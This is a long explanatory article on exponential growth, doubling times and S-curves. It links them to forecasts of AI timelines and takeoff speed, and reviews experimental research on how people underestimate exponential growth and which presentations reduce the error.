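# Exponential growth, AI progress and the time left to decide

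## What are exponential growth, compressed timelines and decision time?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal interval of time. Money at compound interest, yeast colonies and epidemics in their early weeks all grow this way. Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) describe its progress as exponential because some measures of what AI systems can do have kept doubling. They conclude that the public may underestimate what repeated doubling leads to, and that governments and other institutions may have less time than usual to settle the questions AI raises. In this debate, "exponential" often just means "fast", and a person with "short timelines" may expect AI to arrive soon, to transform the world quickly once it has arrived, or both.

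### Linear and exponential growth

Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period, while exponential growth adds a constant percentage of what is already there. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a study of population and natural resources by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates the difference with a miser. If he hides 10 dollars under his mattress every year, his hoard grows linearly. If he invests 100 dollars at 7 percent, he earns 7 dollars in the first year, 7.49 in the second and just over 8 in the third, because the interest also earns interest. The table shows both methods over fifty years, each starting with 100 dollars.

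| Year | 10 dollars added each year | 7 percent added each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 197 |
| 20 | 300 | 387 |
| 30 | 400 | 761 |
| 40 | 500 | 1,497 |
| 50 | 600 | 2,946 |

For the first ten years, the money under the mattress is ahead of the investment. Exponential growth can be slow, and anyone who judged the two methods by their first decade would have picked the wrong one. The interest rate never changes, but the investment gains 97 dollars in the first decade and about 1,450 in the fifth.

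The natural way to describe such growth is by its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If x₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after a time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

After one doubling time the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled. After three doubling times it is eight times its starting value.

Researchers often report a yearly growth factor instead of a doubling time. If g is the yearly factor and T is the doubling time in years, then g = 2^(1/T) and T = log 2 / log g. A quantity that quadruples every year, for example, has a doubling time of six months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought estimate that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year, which is a doubling time of about five and a half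 months. A doubling time of four months gives a yearly factor of 8, while one of seven months gives a factor of about 3.3. Over three years the first quantity grows 512-fold and the second about 35-fold, so a modest disagreement about doubling times can lead to a very large one about the level a quantity will reach.

For small percentages, dividing 70 by the yearly growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years. A sum growing at 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years, and one growing at 2 percent in about 35. This shortcut fails when growth is rapid. For a quantity that quadruples every year (growth of 300 percent), it gives a doubling time of less than three months, but the true figure is six months.

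Exponential growth can be described by its growth rate or its doubling time. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, used both descriptions in an experiment on exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, often by treating it as closer to a straight line. They told some participants that infections in a hypothetical epidemic were growing by 9 percent a day and others that infections were doubling every 8 days, which is nearly the same rate.

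### The pond

*The Limits to Growth* also retells a French children's riddle in its opening chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*. A water lily in a pond doubles in size every day, and if nobody cuts it back, it will cover the whole pond in 30 days. The owner decides to leave it alone until it covers half the pond. That happens on day 29, which leaves him one day to save the pond.

The lily covers a quarter of the pond on day 28, an eighth on day 27 and about 3 percent on day 25. On day 20, with two thirds of the month gone, it covers a tenth of one percent. Each doubling adds as much area as the lily already covered, so half of the final area appears on the last day and three quarters of it in the last two. The same pattern appears in the old legend of the chessboard, with one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The sixty-fourth square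 requires one grain more than the other sixty-three together.

Exponential growth also means that raising the limit adds little time. If the pond were four times as large, the owner would gain two days. Multiplying the limit by k delays reaching it by T · log₂ k. Meadows and colleagues applied this arithmetic to chromium. The reserves known around 1970 would have lasted about 420 years at a constant rate of use, but 95 years with use growing by 2.6 percent a year. With that growth, five times the reserves would last only 154 years. These figures assume that growth continues until the reserves are exhausted, which Meadows and colleagues did not expect. In their more detailed model, chromium becomes expensive as the good ore runs out, and users economise or switch to other metals.

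### Ordinary and logarithmic scales

An exponential curve has no turning point of its own, and where it appears to bend depends on where the chart ends. Suppose someone plots the miser's investment on a chart 30 centimetres high, with zero at the bottom and 3,000 dollars at the top. The line stands at 2 centimetres in year 10, about 4 in year 20, 15 in year 40 and close to the top in year 50, so the investment seems to take off after decades of little growth. If that person extends the chart to year 100, when the investment is worth about 87,000 dollars, and keeps it the same height, the line rises only about one centimetre in the first fifty years, and the bend moves several decades to the right.

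On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 200 dollars takes up as much height as the step from 1,600 to 3,200. If the 30 centimetres now run from 100 to 3,200 dollars, each doubling takes 6 centimetres. The investment climbs 5.9 centimetres every decade, so it forms a straight line. The mattress money climbs 6 centimetres in the first decade, 3.5 in the second and 1.6 in the fifth, so its linear growth appears as a curve that flattens out.

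This is why charts of AI progress so often have a logarithmic axis. A straight line means a constant doubling time, a steeper line means a shorter one, and a change of pace appears as a bend that would be hard to see on an ordinary chart. But absolute amounts are hard to read, because the difference between two points a few centimetres apart near the top of the chart may be larger than any value below them.

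### The S-curve

Growth inside a finite space has to stop somewhere. An S-curve, also called logistic or sigmoid growth, looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. The standard equation for it is

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K)

where dx/dt is the speed of growth at a given moment, r is the growth rate when the ceiling is still far away, and K is the ceiling. Without the bracket this is the equation of exponential growth, in which the speed is proportional to the size. The bracket acts as a brake, and while x is small the brake is barely on. When the quantity has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, it still grows at 99 percent of the unrestrained rate. At 10 percent of the ceiling, a pure exponential from the same small start would be only about 11 percent higher, a gap that rough measurements could easily miss. Even at half the ceiling the pure exponential is just one doubling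 time ahead.

Early measurements therefore contain very little information about where the ceiling is. A long run of steady doublings does not prove that five more will follow. Growth must level off eventually, but knowing this does not help predict when.

The shape of the curve near the limit also affects how much time people have to act. In the riddle, the lily keeps doubling at the same rate until it covers the whole pond, so it grows from half the pond to nine tenths in less than a day. If it followed an S-curve with the same early doubling time, that growth would take more than three days.

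### Short timelines and compressed timelines

A short timeline is a forecast that a given AI capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), will arrive soon. AGI loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A compressed timeline is a period in which much more technological change happens per calendar year than before. Much of the literature discusses this speed of change under the name "takeoff", the passage from the first AGI to far more powerful systems or to a transformed world.

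OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* treats when AGI arrives and how fast the takeoff is afterward as separate questions. AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff could be slow or fast. Many at the company thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, proposes measuring the speed of research by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, a field makes in each calendar year. Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and compares three views of what happens next. On the first, those fields make centuries' worth of progress within months. On the second, it takes a few years to reach a world that people today would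 not recognise. On the third, which Cotra suspects is held by most people who are sceptical of extreme risks from AI, research speeds up modestly or merely avoids slowing down. All three views assume the same short timeline to the arrival of this AI, but the third does not involve a compressed timeline afterwards.

Someone can just as coherently believe the reverse, that AGI is forty years away but a century of technological change will follow it within a decade. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sets the date aside in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and asks what happens in the five to ten years after powerful AI exists. He predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in that period, or roughly ten years of progress per calendar year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar or higher ratio for technology as a whole.

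A compressed timeline need not involve exponential growth. If every calendar year for a decade brought ten years' worth of progress, progress would be fast but linear. AI capability can also keep doubling while the rest of the world changes slowly. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), distinguishes how quickly AI capabilities improve from how quickly their impact on a given field grows. The second depends much more on decisions about deployment and on bottlenecks, which are steps that don't speed up with the rest and so limit the overall pace.

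The two ideas are logically separate but related in practice, and forecasters disagree even about the direction of the link. Cotra notes that people who expect a slow takeoff probably also expect a longer wait before it begins. OpenAI thought an early arrival would make a slow takeoff more likely, because less spare computing hardware would be available to the first AGI. Cotra also observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use a weaker definition of it, which exaggerates how long they seem to expect the later stages to take.

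### Decision time

Decision time is the time between when a problem becomes clear enough to act on and when it is too late to act. If the lily doubles in a time T, an owner who reacts when it covers a fraction p of the water has T · log₂(1/p) left before it covers the whole pond. With a doubling time of one day, he has one day if he waits until the pond is half covered, three days if he reacts at an eighth, and between six and seven if he reacts at 1 percent. If clearing the lily takes two days, waiting until it covers half the pond is too late, because only one day is left.

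Real problems rarely have such a clear threshold. Meadows and colleagues warned that humanity, like the owner, might have very little time to react to a shortage of farmland, but added that symptoms such as rising food prices would appear long before the land ran out. Whether decision time is short therefore depends partly on which signs people accept as sufficient. Meadows and colleagues also describe "overshoot from decision delay", in which a society passes a limit because it decided too late.

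A short timeline leaves fewer years to prepare before the capability exists, while a compressed timeline leaves less time for each decision afterwards. If governments would have had twenty years to write rules for a new technology at the old pace, they would have two at ten times the pace. In a country that elects its parliament every four years, those two years may pass without an election about it.

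### The chain of claims

Put together, these ideas form an argument with five steps:

1. People underestimate quantities that keep doubling.
2. AI capability is a quantity that keeps doubling.
3. AI progress therefore takes people by surprise.
4. AI will speed up other technology so much that decades of change fit into a few years.
5. Institutions will then run out of time to decide hard questions well.

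These steps depend on each other less than their order suggests. People could be poor at judging doubling, and AI progress could still level off before that weakness did much harm. If AI does surprise them, exponential growth bias is only one possible cause. They may not have tried a recent system, or they may be engaged in motivated reasoning, judging a claim by whether they want it to be true. Whether AI will speed up other technology is separate from these questions of psychology. It depends on how much AI adds to research effort (the total thinking work that goes into research) and on how far experiments, factories and regulators hold the results back.

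The last step could hold even if nobody had the bias. Officials who understood exponential growth perfectly would still run short of time if technology moved ten times faster and their procedures did not. But the step does require the speed-up to be uneven, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. If deliberation, negotiation and law-making accelerated as much as technology did, the same history would play out in fewer years.

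## How badly do people misjudge exponential growth?

In the best-known experiment on exponential growth bias, from 1975, the psychologists W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a pollution index: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They then asked what the index would be in 1979, five years after the last value. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of the participants gave less than half the correct value and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

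Other experiments have found much smaller errors, largely because the error grows with the number of doublings the question covers. Suppose someone ignores compounding on the miser's 100 dollars at 7 percent and adds 7 dollars every year. After ten years, or about one doubling, they expect 170 dollars instead of 197, which is 14 percent too low. After fifty years, the same mistake gives 450 dollars instead of 2,946, which is 85 percent too low. The pollution index doubles about seven times between its last value and 1979, so errors there can be larger still.

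### How much of the 1975 result survives?

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and sees it as an example of experienced researchers underestimating exponential dynamics themselves. Hamann also warns researchers against citing a classic result without checking it.

The percentages depend on which value counts as correct, and a different target would change some more than others. Five yearly values span only four intervals. When Wagenaar used the same numbers again in 1978, with H. Timmers, they continued the series for four more intervals, to about 8,100. An answer of 10,000 is less than half of 22,000 but more than 8,100, so the 90 percent figure could shrink considerably with the lower target. The very low answers would still be very low, because anyone who answered below a tenth of 22,000 was also below 28 percent of 8,100.

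The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but later experiments also found that people underestimate exponential growth. Most participants still answered too low when researchers told them the growth rate or paid them for accuracy.

### A growth factor that is too small

Wagenaar and Sagaria proposed that people apply the right rule with the wrong number. They multiply by the same factor at every step, as they should, but the factor is too small. If the true factor per step is e^b (where e is about 2.718), people multiply by

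α · e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and α measures how willing they are in general to name large numbers. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) puts α at 1 or a little above and β typically below 0.2.

For the pollution index, b is 1, so five steps multiply the last value by e^5, or about 148. Someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 multiplies by e^0.2, or about 1.22, at each step, which comes to only about 2.7 over five steps. This person expects the index to rise from 148 to about 400, but the correct answer is about 22,000. Raising α to 1.1 increases the estimate to only about 650, even though α applies at each of the five steps.

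When asked to extrapolate one year at a time, people used the same multiplier at every step. Wagenaar and Timmers considered this the most direct evidence for the model, because someone drawing a straight line would have added a constant amount instead.

### Do people see a curve of a different kind?

Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objected to the whole approach. Many different curves pass through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. If the experimenter never states the rule behind the numbers, the exponential continuation is no more correct than the others, and a participant who continues the series along a gentler curve has not made a mistake.

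This objection does not apply to a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Gideon Keren, which Jones reanalysed. Keren told some participants that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, that inflation over that period was 70 percent, and that the rate would stay the same. He asked them to predict the price 13 years later. The only correct answer is $2,971. The median answer was $20.70, less than a hundredth of that.

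Keren explained this with a version of the 1975 model in which α applies once to the whole forecast. To arrive at $20.70, a participant would have to start from a price of $5.73 instead of $3.00 and let it grow for 2.43 years instead of 13. Jones found this implausible because the participants had just read the correct numbers and had no reason to use others. He suggested that they perceive a quadratic instead of an exponential curve. A quadratic is the simplest polynomial that speeds up, and its yearly increase grows by a constant amount. The quadratic that best fits the four prices reaches $55.40 after 13 years, which is more than twice the median answer but far closer to it than $2,971.

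Jones also compared Keren's results across countries. Keren's first participants were Canadians who had lived with low inflation, while those in his two later experiments were Israelis who had lived with high inflation. The Canadians' estimates fell below the quadratic and the Israelis' above it. Jones argued that we should expect this difference if people start from a quadratic and then learn from experience how fast prices can rise. The older model can also fit the difference, but only by changing both its parameters after the fact. In his reply, Keren maintained that the underestimation is well documented but conceded that the mental process behind it is less clear.

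### More data makes the answers worse

Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether 128 psychology students in Leiden would recognise exponential growth better if they saw more values from a curve. They described the same curves with three, five or seven values, and gave the students 20 seconds for each problem. For example, some students saw the pollution numbers as 3, 20 and 148, while others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148.

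An early version of Jones's theory predicted that answers would rise as students saw more values, because a polynomial that passes through all of them becomes steeper. Instead, the answers fell by about a factor of three between three values and seven. The table compares the students' typical answers for this curve with three ways of continuing it. The typical answers were calculated from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the responses.

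| Values shown | Typical answer | Straight line through first and last value | Best-fitting quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 293 | 737 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 440 | 293 | 735 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 320 | 293 | 722 | 8,100 |

The students' answers were close to Jones's quadratic with three values and close to a straight line with seven. A quadratic alone cannot explain this change, since it gives nearly the same answer in all three rows.

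The students also took almost no account of how steep a curve was. When shown five values, they typically guessed between three and three and a half times the last value, for both the gentlest and the steepest of the four curves. The correct multiples were about 55 for the gentlest and about 600 for the steepest. Showing them fewer values made them more willing to guess a large number, but no more sensitive to steepness.

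Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when the numbers decreased, in both tables and graphs, and that about a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers met the statistical standard. In 1979 the same two researchers published three experiments that used duckweed spreading over a pond instead of numbers, a problem similar to the French lily riddle. According to the summary in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019), people underestimated rapid growth even without numbers, and so did trained professionals and students who had been taught about the error.

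Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing to a spot or by naming a number, and varied the scale of the vertical axis and the amount of noise in the data. People continued the linear trends precisely and with little bias, so their trouble with exponential growth cannot come from a general inability to extrapolate. In a similar task with epidemic curves, Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found the largest underestimates on ordinary scales and late in the epidemic.

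### Compound interest

Pollution that nearly triples every year is an unusual case. Savings grow slowly, most adults have some experience with them, and a question about them has only one right answer if researchers state the interest rate.

McGowan and colleagues asked 77 members of the Irish public what €1,000 would be worth if it grew at 5 percent a year. The median answer for five years was €1,250, which is what you get by adding €50 every year and is slightly below the correct €1,276. For 20 years, the median was 84 percent of the correct €2,653. McGowan and colleagues describe this as straight-line growth too, but adding €50 a year would give €2,000, or 75 percent of the correct amount, so the median participant seems to have made some allowance for compounding. Nine people guessed more than double the correct amount.

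The public did far worse when asked to imagine paying in €1,000 every year. After 40 years the fund would hold €126,840, but the median answer was about a third of that, or roughly €43,000. The payments alone come to €40,000. Someone who ignored compounding but counted simple interest on every payment would have answered €81,000, so exponential growth bias explains only part of the error. McGowan and colleagues attribute the rest to people failing to add up the contributions.

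They also tested 39 people, nearly all researchers, at a conference on economics and psychology. Participants had 30 seconds and no calculator to work out what €1,000 would become after 30 years at 5 percent interest. Their median answer was €4,500, close to the correct €4,322. But a quarter answered below about €2,500, the figure without compounding, and another quarter answered more than €16,900. As a group they knew to adjust for compounding, but many adjusted by the wrong amount.

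Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, turned this kind of error into a model with a single parameter. They treat a biased person as someone who believes that part of the interest earns further interest while the rest goes under the mattress. For an amount P at interest rate i over t years, that person expects

P · [(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α) · i · t]

In this model α stands for accuracy, unlike the α of 1975. At α = 1 the formula gives the correct compound value, and at α = 0 it gives simple interest, which grows in a straight line.

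One dollar growing at 9 percent a year becomes $2.37 after ten years. A person with an α of 0, who ignores compounding completely, expects $1.90, and one with an α of 0.5 expects $2.00. After 40 years the dollar becomes $31.41, but the two expect $4.60 and $7.62. The estimate of a person halfway along the scale is much closer to that of someone who ignores compounding than to the right answer, especially over longer periods.

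This model also avoids the 1975 model's awkward implication that a person with a small β is wrong even after a single year, before any compounding has taken place. The two models also make different predictions about assets that lose value. An asset that loses 10 percent a year retains 59 percent of its value after five years. Under this model, someone who ignores compounding expects 50 percent, while under the 1975 model, someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 expects 90 percent. Levy and Tasoff found that people guess too low, as their own model predicts.

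They then estimated α for a representative sample of Americans, paying them for accurate answers to financial questions. Participants worked online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. About a third had an α of 0, the median was 0.53, and 96 percent were below 1. Levy and Tasoff again put the fully biased group at about one third in the published version, *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* (2016).

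### Does the bias cost people money?

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the bias outside the laboratory in 2009. They measured it from a single question in the 1977 and 1983 rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances, a survey of American households. According to Levy and Tasoff, households with more bias had more short-term debt relative to their income, held a smaller share of their assets in stocks and had a lower net worth. Respondents weren't paid for correct answers, so some of the measured bias may be carelessness.

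In the 2012 draft of Levy and Tasoff's study, which paid participants for accurate answers, full accuracy was associated with 62 percent more life savings than full bias among people of similar income, education and age. McGowan and colleagues cite a range of 55 to 90 percent more assets from the published version, worth about $88,000 to $93,000.

These differences are large, but they are correlations. A person who underestimates compound interest sees less reason to save, which would explain the pattern. But people may also learn about compounding by watching their savings grow, or careful people may both save more and take more trouble over survey questions.

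### Do people know that they are wrong?

A bias does less damage if people are aware of it, because they can look up the answer or ask someone. To test for this awareness, Levy and Tasoff let laboratory participants buy the correct answers to financial questions. The participants' errors cost them $13.94 on average, so someone who foresaw the loss and was indifferent to risk should have been willing to pay up to that amount. On average, participants were willing to pay $5.76. Levy and Tasoff calculate that participants expected to earn 74 percent more than they actually earned.

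People might also offer less because they dislike paying for help or want to solve the problem themselves. Risk aversion is an unlikely explanation, since a cautious person would pay extra for certainty.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, offered participants help with only the arithmetic on tasks of varying complexity. The amount participants would pay for this help was almost unrelated to how much it would have helped them. The researchers conclude that people do not understand how much of their error comes from poor arithmetic and how much from misunderstanding how growth works. Someone who doubts an answer can therefore still ask for the wrong kind of help.

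### What causes the error?

The simplest explanation is that people extend a straight line. It fits best for compound interest, where a third of Levy and Tasoff's sample behaved as if compounding did not exist. Averages can be misleading, however. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that average estimates of COVID-19 cases formed nearly a straight line, although some participants had drawn a curve. The explanation doesn't fit the Leiden experiment, where students who saw only three numbers answered well above a straight line.

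A second possibility is that people notice the curve but anchor on its early values and adjust too little. Wagenaar and Timmers thought people judge growth by the first few differences between neighbouring values. In a rising series these differences are small, and they get smaller when the same curve is divided into more steps, which would explain why people gave lower answers when they saw more values. It would also explain why falling series are easier to judge, because their largest differences come first. But if the students who saw three values had inferred a higher growth rate from those differences, they should have responded more to steep curves than the other students did, and they did not.

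Difficulty with arithmetic must also play some part. Keren's question requires raising 1.7 to the thirteenth power, which hardly anyone can do in their head. But Levy and Tasoff's participants were free to use calculators, and neither age nor education was related to their accuracy. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) also cites evidence of the bias among people with advanced training in mathematics. A calculator doesn't help someone who uses the wrong method, such as multiplying 9 percent by ten years instead of compounding it.

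Most of these experiments record a single number from each participant, and different ways of thinking can lead to the same number. Someone who expects one dollar to become $1.90 may believe that interest works that way, or may know that the true figure is higher but have no quick way to calculate it. Similarly, a quadratic or weakened exponential formula may reproduce participants' answers without describing how they reached them. Experiments can partly separate these possibilities by stating the rule, supplying the arithmetic or asking for one step at a time. The results so far suggest that different people make different mistakes.

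Laboratory tasks also remove a reason for low forecasts that is common elsewhere, the expectation that growth will level off, as in an S-curve. Keren told his participants that inflation would stay the same, and Wagenaar and Timmers told theirs that the process would continue uninhibited. Nobody gives such a guarantee about a real epidemic or technology, so a person who forecasts a low number may be bad at compounding, or may compound correctly but expect growth to slow. To tell which, a researcher has to ask separately how fast the person thinks the quantity will grow and how large the person thinks it will become at that rate.

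## Does presenting growth differently correct the error?

Some ways of presenting growth reduce the error considerably, and a few remove it for the typical person on a particular task. Researchers have replaced growth rates with doubling times, asked for dates instead of quantities, turned rising series into falling ones and redrawn graphs. Most of the evidence comes from students and online volunteers who made guesses about epidemics in 2020.

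### Doubling times and time gained

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) gave 459 students at Swiss universities, in fields such as law, medicine and architecture, one of four versions of the same problem. In the problem, a country has 974 cases of a disease. Without countermeasures, cases grow by 26 percent a day, doubling every three days and reaching about a million in 30 days. With measures such as hand-washing and social distancing, they grow by 9 percent a day, doubling every eight days and reaching about 13,000.

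Half the students saw growth rates and half saw doubling times. Within each half, some estimated the number of cases after 30 days and others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. They also estimated the cases avoided or time gained through the measures. The researchers asked them not to use calculators. The table shows the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of the measures.

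| Question | Correct answer | Growth rate given | Doubling time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, no measures | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, with measures | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million, no measures | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to a million, with measures | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
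| Days gained | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Doubling times make the arithmetic easier. Thirty days contain ten doublings of three days each, which a student can count on their fingers, but hardly anyone can compound 26 percent daily growth over thirty days in their head. Even so, the median answer for the fast epidemic was a quarter of the correct number.

Asking for time helped more, partly because the same misjudgement distorts an estimate of time much less than an estimate of quantity. Suppose a student thinks cases double every 3.6 days instead of every 3, but otherwise calculates correctly. She expects a million cases after 36 days, which is 20 percent too late. If she is asked how many cases there will be after 30 days, she answers about 314,000, less than a third of the correct number. This explains why the errors were smaller, but not why fewer students erred in the usual direction.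 The correct answer of 30 days may have been easy to guess, although students who saw doubling times also did well when the answer was 80 days.

The students found it especially hard to judge how many cases the measures would avoid. That number is the difference between the outbreaks with and without the measures, so each student's answer should have matched the difference between their own two estimates. In their 2021 analysis of the same data, Schonger and Sele fitted a line to the answers of students who judged the measures first. Their answers came to 37 percent of that difference on this fit when growth was presented as rates, and 14 percent when it was presented as doubling times. Among students who had already estimated both outbreaks, the figures were 69 percent with growth rates and 81 percent with doubling times. People who want to know what a slowdown would achieve would therefore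 do better to estimate both outcomes first.

### Falling instead of rising numbers

Many kinds of growth can be described as a decline. When prices rise, a dollar buys fewer litres of petrol, and when a population grows, there is less land per person. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each. A series of this kind runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and five years later it should reach about 3.

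The median student took account of 54 to 65 percent of the exponent, compared with about 20 percent in earlier experiments with rising series. A student at 65 percent would answer about 10 instead of 3, which is about four times too high. With the rising pollution index, taking account of the usual 20 percent made the answer about 55 times too low. But the weakest quarter of the students did hardly better than people had done with rising series.

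Some of the students named the year in which the series would reach a given level, instead of its value in 1980. The correct year was always 1980, and even the student three quarters of the way down the ranking typically answered 1980 or 1982. Asking for a date seems to have helped here too, more than forty years before the Swiss experiment.

The gain was smaller with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves that would reach the edge of the chart at the same moment. In 67 percent of the comparisons, the students thought the curve that began steeply and then flattened would get there before the one that began slowly and then sped up.

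### Logarithmic scales, graph reading and raw numbers

Exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and people are good at continuing straight lines, so such a scale should make forecasting easier. Hutzler and colleagues tested this in April 2020 with 122 volunteers. After a briefing on logarithmic scales, each volunteer saw 20 graphs of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and guessed the number of cases on day 30.

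When cases grew by an average of 31 percent a day, guesses from logarithmic graphs were close to the correct number. At 34 percent, they were still better than guesses from ordinary graphs. At 36 to 38 percent, they were mostly better only than guesses from ordinary graphs whose axis ran to 10,000. That axis made the early growth look nearly flat. News charts often have such an axis because they also show a country with a much larger outbreak.

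Ryan and Evers (2021) came to the opposite conclusion in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*. Their participants saw real case numbers from four countries on either a logarithmic or an ordinary axis and predicted the numbers up to ten days ahead.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suggest that studies disagree because reading a graph and extending it are different tasks. They showed 95 students in Vilnius, about half in computer science and half in foreign languages, graphs of hypothetical daily cases in three countries. When asked to read a value of about 300, 86 percent of those with an ordinary scale answered correctly, but only 42 percent of those with a logarithmic one. Many of the others said 500, because the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. When asked which of two countries a third would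 come to resemble, 96 percent of those with the logarithmic scale were right, compared with 60 percent of those with the ordinary one. Numerical forecasts were too low on the ordinary scale and too high on the logarithmic one.

The same students then saw two slides of instruction and answered the questions again. The correct forecast was 640 cases. On the ordinary scale, the computer scientists' average forecast rose from 414 to 615, and the language students' rose from 282 to 406. On the logarithmic scale, the share of computer scientists who read the value correctly rose from 35 to 89 percent, while the share of language students rose only from 50 to 58 percent. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the instruction, because the new graphs also had extra labels and gridlines, and no comparison group answered twice without help.

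A simpler remedy is to leave out the graph. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed 334 people from 43 countries three weekly counts of COVID-19 cases from real but unnamed countries. The participants predicted the counts for the next two weeks and earned a bonus for accuracy. On a logarithmic scale, those who saw a graph missed on average 48 percent of the later growth, and those who saw plain numbers missed 37 percent. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics widened the gap from 11 to 18 percentage points.

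The remedies can't be strictly ranked because these experiments measure error in such different ways. The largest gain within a single experiment came from combining doubling times with a question about time, which cut the share of Swiss students who underestimated the fast epidemic from 90 to 21 percent. Using plain numbers instead of graphs removed about a quarter of the error. Logarithmic scales can do harm if readers need the actual values.

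### Why does knowing about the bias not remove it?

At the end of their experiment, Schonger and Sele asked the students how they thought most others had answered the question about the fast epidemic. Among those who had estimated case numbers, 83 percent of the students given growth rates and 91 percent of those given doubling times thought most others had guessed too low. But 90 percent of the growth-rate group and 67 percent of the doubling-time group had guessed too low themselves.

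Schonger and Sele compare this to an optical illusion, which looks the same even after people recognise it. People can also know the direction of an error without knowing its size. The median student who was given a growth rate answered 15,000, and the correct answer was 67 times higher. If such a student had suspected a bias and multiplied their answer by ten, it would still have been far too low. Some students may also have thought that only other people make this mistake, and others may not have thought about the bias until the researchers asked about it, after they had given their own answers.

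Doing a calculation works better than vaguely adjusting a guess upward. Schonger and Sele recommend estimating the doubling time by dividing 72, instead of the usual 70, by the percentage growth rate. At 26 percent a day, this gives 2.8 days, or nearly eleven doublings in a month. Someone who rounds up to eleven gets about two million cases, which is twice the correct number but much closer than 15,000.

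### Does correcting the error change people's views?

Banerjee and colleagues found that people who underestimated growth more also reported following health advice less, but they could not show that one caused the other. The best evidence that correcting the misperception changes people's views on policy comes from three online studies that Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran with Americans in the second half of March 2020, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*.

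In the first study, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the past five days. They underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7 percent on average, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Participants were recalling recent news instead of continuing a known series, so some of the error may reflect how closely they had followed the news.

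The second study gave half the participants a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American cases were in fact doubling every three days. The warning partly corrected their guesses, and they supported social distancing more than the others did. But it also told them the doubling time, which the others might not have known.

The third study avoids this problem because everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time. Half the participants estimated the number 15 days ahead in a single step, while the other half worked towards it in five three-day steps. The stepwise estimates were 173 percent higher, and this group supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly.

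Lammers and colleagues report the differences in support only as p-values, 0.019 in the second study and 0.024 in the third. Differences at least this large would be unlikely if the help had no effect, but the p-values don't measure how large the differences were.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study in November 2020 with 124 German students, most of them in their first semester. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number for 9 April. Those advised to double the number every three days, with space to write down the steps, gave estimates 142 percent higher on average than the others. Their approval of limits on social contact was also about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale.

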